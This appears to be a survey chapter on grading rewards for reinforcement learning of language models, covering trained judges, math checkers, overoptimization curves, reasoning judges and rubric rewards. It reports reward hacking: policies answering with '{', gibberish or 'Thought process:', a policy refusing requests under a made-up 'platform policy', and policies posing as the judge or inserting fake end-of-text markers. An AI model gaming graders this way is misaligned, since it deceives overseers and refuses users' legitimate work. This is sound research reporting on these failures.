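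The judge was trained on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with executable checks. It received a reward of 1.0 for a correct verdict without an inspection and 0.7 for one after an inspection. The penalty for a wrong verdict was 0.7 without an inspection and 0.3 after one. This scheme encouraged the judge to inspect only when the screenshots were likely to be misleading. On recorded OSWorld runs, the trained judge agreed with the executable checks 74.1% of the time without inspection and 82.0% with two rounds of inspection. Agreement was lower in environments it had not trained on, at 77.5% for phone tasks and 62.8% for web tasks.

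Wang and colleagues then used the grader to train a 4B policy on 206 OSWorld tasks. During training, the grader agreed with the executable checks 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the same system with an untrained judge. It requested inspections in about 4% of cases, so most rewards were based on screenshots. Its false negative rate was 4.6%, and it gave no verdict in 0.4% of cases. These errors can account for at most 5 of the 18.6 points of disagreement, so at least 13% of all runs must have been failures that the grader accepted. A policy can learn to repeat such failures if they follow a pattern.

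The policy still improved. The table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts, according to the executable checks. The policy was not trained on the 74 multi-application tasks.

| Reward | All 280 tasks | 74 multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| ZeroGUI, a grader that uses only screenshots | 45.4% | 20.3% |
| VeriCUA with an untrained judge | 45.7% | 20.3% |
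| VeriCUA with a trained judge | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The policy trained with the trained judge solved nine more tasks than it had before training, four of them in the multi-application group. It solved only four more than the policy trained with the untrained judge.

Wang and colleagues ran OSWorld's executable checks throughout training to measure agreement with the model graders. They could also have trained a policy using these checks as the reward, but did not. Their experiment therefore ranks three model graders against each other, but does not show how much a developer loses by using the best of them instead of the executable checks.

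## Model graders for mathematics and short answers

Even with an answer key, a checker has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. If the key lists π/4 and the policy writes 45°, a program that compares the two strings gives a reward of 0. Developers can write rules for converting between forms, or use a language model to judge whether the answers match. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging a program or an agent's run without one. But the model still reads the policy's text, and a policy can learn to write text that gets a wrong answer marked correct.

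### What rule-based checkers miss

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from several models. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people. In mathematics, about 99% or more of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. The table shows the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, that each checker accepted. The last column covers a general science dataset.

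| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify (interprets formulas) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

On the four mathematics datasets, the string-matching checker missed 14% of correct answers on average, and the other two checkers missed 7% to 8%. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

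Correct answers can make up a large share of a checker's rejections even when the checker misses few of them. If a policy solves 80% of problems and the checker misses 7% of its correct answers, 22% of the rejected answers are correct. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to Big-Math problems that another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. In 38.5% of cases, two language models both graded the answer correct, and a manual review of 200 of these cases found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer or the key, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

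These misses hurt training on hard problems. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all zero, so Prime Verifier's misses wasted about 15% of the prompts.

### What training gains from a model's second opinion

Both teams kept the rule-based checker and used a small model to recheck only the answers that the checker rejected. Huang and colleagues first used an ordinary 1.5B reasoning model, which added 25.7% to training time. They also tried the 1.5B verifier from General-Reasoner, a project that extends reasoning training beyond mathematics. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.5B grader, TinyV, which added 6%. The table compares policies trained with and without the second check.

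| Policy | Training problems | Model grader | Rules only | Rules plus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | Untrained 1.5B model | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork-OR1 | General-Reasoner | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebInstruct-Verified | General-Reasoner | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | TinyV | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | TinyV | 57.2 | 60.0 |

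The third row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the other rows give averages over mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so a gap of two points is not decisive by itself, but scores were higher with the model added in all five comparisons. The largest gain came on the science data, where the rules had missed more than half of the correct answers.

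The gains from TinyV depend heavily on one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which contains 250 problems whose answers are difficult to check by rule. A language model graded the results. On this benchmark, TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by only 0.2 points, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose by 1.6. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which rule-based checking was known to fail. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model grader mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify. A developer whose problems all have plain numbers as answers may gain little from a model grader.

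### More accurate graders that policies exploited

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their 1.5B grader by fine-tuning it. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned grader recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. However, it was worse than the original grader when used as part of the reward.

After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. Checking with rules first did not prevent this, because such answers fail the rules and then go to the model grader. The best checkpoint scored 55.6, just above the 55.0 from rules alone. The policy trained on Skywork-OR1 scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 35.9, slightly below its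 36.4 before training.

Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of graders, including empty symbols, claims that the answer was correct and instructions hidden in the answer. Fine-tuning raised one grader's acceptance of false claims of authority from 21.7% to 35.0%. A fine-tuned grader called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted almost none of the tricks. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more opportunity to change the verdict. xVerify also had different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In a training run with the 3B version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through 550 steps.

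Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem with a much larger judge. While they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only opening phrases such as "Solution", which the judge accepted even though it had been given the reference answer.

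They then tested ten near-empty answers. Some were blank spaces or punctuation marks, and others were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, such as "Thought process:". The table shows how often judges accepted them on a dataset covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
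| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of the questions. With this judge, a policy that could solve only 20% of them would get far more reward by writing those two words than by trying to answer.

Huang and colleagues found the same 72B model much less vulnerable. It accepted an average of only 1.2% of their tricks. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question made their own judges much harder to fool. The two teams also used different tricks and problems, so the figures are not directly comparable. A false positive rate depends on both the judge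 and its prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 grading examples. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each question and kept only the first sentence, which usually describes a plan but doesn't solve the problem. They labeled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set.

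On general reasoning questions, an earlier 7B grader trained only on the original examples accepted "Thought process:" as an answer 10.9% of the time. The repaired 7B grader accepted it 2.0% of the time and still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The fragments contained none of the ten test answers, so the repair carried over to answers not used in training, including punctuation. However, the 32B version still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of these questions. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

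### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A weakness does no harm in training if the policy never finds it. Huang and colleagues' untrained 1.5B grader accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet their policy did not exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the risk depends on how often the policy produces a trick as well as how often the judge accepts it. They call the product the trick's exposure:

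$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of rollouts per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards for the trick in each step. With 256 rollouts and a p of 4%, a judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time would reward it about 6.5 times per step, compared with about 1.3 times for a judge that accepts it 13% of the time.

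Lyu and colleagues measured FPR by testing seven judges against 14 kinds of trick on 471 problems. They estimated p by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of training problems. They recorded their predictions before training. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

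The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, initially used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with tricks. In the main runs they planted all 14 tricks, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They varied these shares between runs so that a trick's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judges. Six further runs started from policies with only two planted tricks, one that the policy produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often.

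Models exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs and in all six runs with two tricks. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first trick exploited.

| Measure | Main runs with exploitation | Runs with two planted tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's false positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

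In four more runs, the researchers blocked one trick with a rule and predicted which trick the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, while those based on the false positive rate were correct in none. Blocking a trick that the policy had previously exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy switched to another.

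Exposure also predicted when exploitation happened. With twice the exposure, it took about half as many steps. But exploitation happened only on hard problems. On these, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted trick earned a reward well above its group's average and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, mostly because the policy's answers were correct, so an accepted trick had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

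These results help explain what happened to Huang and colleagues' graders. Lyu and colleagues trained policies with both the fine-tuned grader and the untrained one, starting from the same models. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned grader with all three random seeds but the untrained grader with only one, although the fine-tuned grader was more accurate on ordinary answers.

The method predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second trick that the judge accepted more often replaced the first later in training. The method also covers only tricks that someone has thought to test. The evidence comes from a single small policy with tricks planted in its training data, and in three control runs without planted tricks, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy found its tricks without planting, but they sampled 8,192 answers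 per step, 32 times as many, which gave rare answers more chances to appear.

### Partial credit for overlapping words

A softer alternative to exact matching is to reward an answer for the words it shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The F1 score combines them:

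$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 gives partial credit for shared words, whether or not the answer is partly right. If the reference is "University of Oxford", the answer "Oxford" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The wrong answer "University of Cambridge" shares two of three words with the reference and scores 0.67.

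It can still be the better reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions required two to four linked facts. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. They graded every policy by exact match on seven sets of questions, where the untrained model scored 0.092. The table gives each run's best result within the first 180 steps.

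| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.052 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.035 |
| F1 with format minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.030 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match accuracy with every seed. If the three rewards were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 27, and some reward would come last with every seed one time in nine. The gap with F1 is only 1.2 and 1.9 points for two of the seeds, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on. When training past 180 steps is included for the runs that continued, the average for exact match rises to 0.294, compared with 0.318 for F1, so part of the gap may reflect slower learning with exact match rather than a lower limit on accuracy.

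The likely cause is that exact-match rewards were sparse. Early in training, the policy gave an exact match less than 5% of the time. If every question were equally hard, about 79% of groups of five answers would contain no match and so provide no signal. The policy trained on exact match mainly failed by not finishing. On questions that required several facts, it ended 22.8% of its runs without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained on F1.

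F1 is not always the better reward. Jayadas and colleagues describe a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which policies trained on F1 stopped giving final answers and did worse than those trained on exact match. F1 did better than exact match only after the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. Another study found F1 better at 7 billion parameters. Jayadas and colleagues trained their own F1 policy without such a penalty, and it kept answering. They could not say what triggers the failure.

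### Other soft comparisons with a reference

As described earlier, rewarding the probability of the reference answer can work about as well as a pass/fail reward in mathematics. A policy cannot exploit this reward by answering "{", because the trainer scores the reference text instead of the policy's own answer. But the reward still depends on the form of the reference answer. If the policy's reasoning leads it to write 45°, it may give a reference answer of π/4 a low probability, just as a string match would reject 45° because it is written differently.

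*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used a reward based on shared entries in a medical vocabulary, which compares meanings instead of words. Both this reward and a judge served as proxies for exact match, and the judge worked better. A policy trained with the overlap reward reached an exact-match accuracy of 0.592 on clinical questions, compared with 0.667 for one trained with the judge. Combining the two rewards raised accuracy by about three more points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

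*EvidenceRL* (2026) accepted a diagnosis if its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was similar enough to the reference's. A judge agreed with 97.2% of these acceptances for untrained models and 98.0% after training. Most of the 145 false positives were closely related diagnoses, so the policies showed no sign of learning to exploit the similarity score.

Training with a judge's rewards also worked nearly as well as training with reference answers in *FORGE* (2026), which trains a policy to choose the form in which a second, unchanged model receives retrieved evidence. The system's F1 was 58.6 when a judge supplied all the rewards and 59.5 when the rewards came from reference answers. However, the researchers had used labeled data to choose the training settings, so the judge did not entirely replace reference answers.

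### When the score hides worse answers

Retrieval systems can also reward an answer for being supported by the documents it draws on. This is useful for long answers, which rarely have a single correct wording, but a short quotation can be well supported and still leave most of the question unanswered. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies could raise such a reward by copying. The checker marked models' own sentences as unsupported more than three times as often as copied ones. During GRPO training, Qwen3.5-9B's copied share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

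Policies rewarded for following retrieved evidence do not always learn to copy it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used such a reward for medical reasoning. The overlap between the policy's sentences and the evidence was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a complete match, only slightly higher than the 0.31 after supervised training alone. In a manual review of 50 runs, 78% combined several passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* discourages copying by giving credit only for sentences that the policy writes itself. When scored by a separate checker, the policy trained this way wrote more supported sentences of its own and copied less.

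Comparing answers with a reference rules out some of these shortcuts, since copying a long passage lowers precision. But Verma describes a search agent whose F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Average F1 can stay the same when a policy gives fewer exact answers but more partial matches. For example, it can be 0.50 if half the answers are exactly right and the rest share no words with the reference, or if every answer is only a partial match.

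## Policies trained on one judge and graded by a stronger one

When no program can check the answers, as with essays or personal advice, paying people to grade a policy throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a strong model instead. They treat its ratings as the standard and train weaker graders to imitate its labels on a set of answers. They then train a policy on a weaker grader's scores and have the strong model grade the policy's answers to new prompts. Because the weaker grader learned from the strong model, a growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the weaker grader's imitation errors.

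### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. During training, the scores given by the smaller model kept rising, while those given by the standard rose at first and later fell.

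They fitted the standard's score R, measured from the starting policy's average, with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so α is the gain at that point. β determines how quickly further drift erodes the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score equals β times d. The whole gain has disappeared once d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. The formula does not hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

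α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small and large reward models therefore gave similar gains early on, but the policy could drift further under a large one before its answers got worse. The table shows the effect for invented coefficients, with α fixed at 1.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Score at the peak | KL divergence when the gain is gone |
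|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

Normally distributed noise in the scores would weaken the improvement but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and the policy may then write answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

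A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not raise the stronger judge's score at any given KL divergence.

More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove in a simplified model that the largest attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. When M is the limiting factor, increasing it from 1,000 to 1 million raises the gain by only about 41%. Their measurements, with a 70B model as the standard and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M closely. But they selected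 and reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for policies that could manipulate a grader. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but an 8-billion-parameter policy has since manipulated one.

### Judges with and without written reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard. It scored each answer in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained judges built from Qwen3 models on its scores for about 164,000 answers.

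Judges without reasoning, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Judges with reasoning, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the standard's written reasoning and score. They then trained with GRPO on a reward that fell as the squared error of their score rose. This second stage mainly reduced the share of malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

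Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigned a probability of 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward was 7.4. The stronger judge then graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

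Most policies trained on judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from their training judge. The standard's score for the same policies rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, and none stopped the hacking.

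With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the two scores rose together. The standard's score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The standard, a far larger model than either judge, ended up rating these policies very highly. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7B parameters, did less well. They reached a higher peak than those trained on a 1.7B judge without reasoning, but they also got worse afterward.

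### What the highly rated policies had learned

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. In one case, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing "platform policy", and added a line marking the end of its response. Below that line, it called the refusal correct and helpful. It then made up a platform policy banning essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words, and repeated several times that the request violated this policy.

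The stronger judge gave this output a 9. In its written reasoning, it described the invented policy as real and the refusal as correct, and it reported nothing adversarial in the output. Its instructions had told it to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

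The trick also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table shows win rates statistically adjusted for style. The second row is for a later policy trained on a judge that compares pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
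| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on an 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

In creative writing, a small policy that refused requests ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, even though the benchmark differs from the training setup in its judge, its prompts and its use of pairwise comparison. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

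### Which features of the judge mattered

Further experiments tested why the reasoning judges produced such high ratings. The table shows each judge's agreement with the standard on a test set, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Standard's score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
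| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard, then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard, then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

The standard wrote a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's score from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added little once the judge was trained and did not stop the policies from hacking it. Written reasoning was not enough to prevent hacking either. The two judges that learned to reason by GRPO alone, without access to the standard's reasoning, led to the same hacking as judges with no reasoning.

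Policies earned higher ratings from the stronger judge when the judges used to train them reasoned at greater length. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on the stronger judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort, and the resulting judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer, respectively. Policies hacked the low-effort judge most severely. Training with the medium-effort judge produced better-rated policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but their ratings were still lower on average than those of policies trained with the high-effort judge.

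Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the standard's reasoning is essential, but the refusals suggest this is probably because a judge that copies the standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. A policy that learns to fool the judge would then also fool the standard. The ratings therefore can't show that reasoning judges produce better answers. The slow rise before step 700 may reflect real improvement, but checking this would require a measure that the policies had not learned to fool.

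Liu and colleagues also trained policies with pairwise judges, rewarding each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so training took about six times as long. The standard again rated the policy highly only when the training judge reasoned. The policy trained with the reasoning judge inserted false end-of-text markers, praised its own answers and invented requirements that its answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked down the other answer for missing them.

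Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking with a similar design. They trained a 32B judge on Reddit votes for short stories to serve as the standard, then used it to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt and training favors the one the judge prefers. In seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained on judges without reasoning reached a higher peak rating from the standard. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the peak was 961 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) when the judge did not reason and 803 when it did. The latter policy then fell to 501 by step 460.

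The two results may be compatible. The judge that Raychev and colleagues used as the standard gave verdicts without reasoning, so their reasoning judges had no reasoning to copy and learned from the verdicts alone. Judges trained in a similar way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Raychev and colleagues' main ratings also stop at about 460 steps, well before the scores of Liu and colleagues' policies rose sharply. A limited follow-up with a different judge as the standard was inconclusive.

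### When a policy fools the standard too

A judge's verdicts on mathematics problems can be checked when the answers are known. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not see the reference answers. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Training on a verifiable reward gave 77.3%.

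The policy had learned to write comments as if it were the judge. Early in training, at the 30% mark, these comments appeared in about 90% of its answers, and by the 60% mark they appeared in nearly all of them. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions at once. Adding a critic worked better. The same model also learned to argue against each solution before the judge decided, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

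Stronger judges are harder to fool, but policies can still learn to fool them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where this was recorded, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. With a 0.5B policy, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 45% to 99% for a 1.5B judge, from 27% to 86% for a 3B judge and from 16% to 47% for a 7B judge from the same family. Training on the true answers instead of a judge's verdicts raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave no clear gain for the 0.5B policy.

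Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether answers that fool one judge also fool others. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to grade-school problems and trained on those verdicts, in a format that left little room for reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the same answers, without training the policy on their verdicts.

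| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's figures imply that Qwen3-14B accepted about 65% of all answers before training and 80% afterward. A researcher who used it as the standard would have reported a large improvement where there was none. The format made this case unusually severe. When the policies could reason step by step and began with 76% to 88% accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points.

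So a stronger judge's approval is evidence of quality only if the policy's outputs do not also fool that judge. Using a judge from another model family helps only partly, as the results for Llama and Gemma show.

Zhou found a better remedy for problems with a definite answer. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay, people still need to read a sample of the outputs, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals.

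## Rubric scores for medical, scientific and other open-ended answers

No program can check medical advice, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. A rubric turns that list into a reward, and researchers hoped it would work somewhat like a set of unit tests. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the dosing formula, recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and explaining why an initial dose should correct only part of the deficit. A judge should make fewer mistakes on these narrower questions than when deciding whether the whole answer is good.

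Partial credit also gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a rubric with a computed retrieval score. Rewards differed within the group in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward, and retrieval improved by up to 6%.

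A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that a bad answer scores high even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. A better judge can fix only the first problem. Unit tests mostly have the second, because running them doesn't require a judge to interpret the criteria.

### The first gains

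Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The baseline was a policy trained on the same judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. The policy trained with the best rubric reward beat the baseline by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

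For that best reward, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts. This suggests that the gain came more from telling the judge what to look for than from splitting its decision into parts.

A further experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
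| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two thirds of the best rubric's lead over the plain rating. GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from it without giving better answers would have scored well there too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because that benchmark has multiple-choice answers.

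In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary user requests. For each of 130,000 requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways to fail. The same model then scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, and a program also checked items such as required keywords. They used DPO rather than GRPO, with pairs of answers saved before training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

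| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

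The checklist clearly helped the 72B judge, and it was the only source of preferences that lowered none of the five scores. But the Skywork reward model did better on the two general chat benchmarks. On IFEval, which uses programs to grade answers, the checklist raised the strict score by only 0.1 points, although a looser version of the score rose from 75.0 to 77.3. Grading with the checklist took about four days on eight H100 GPUs.

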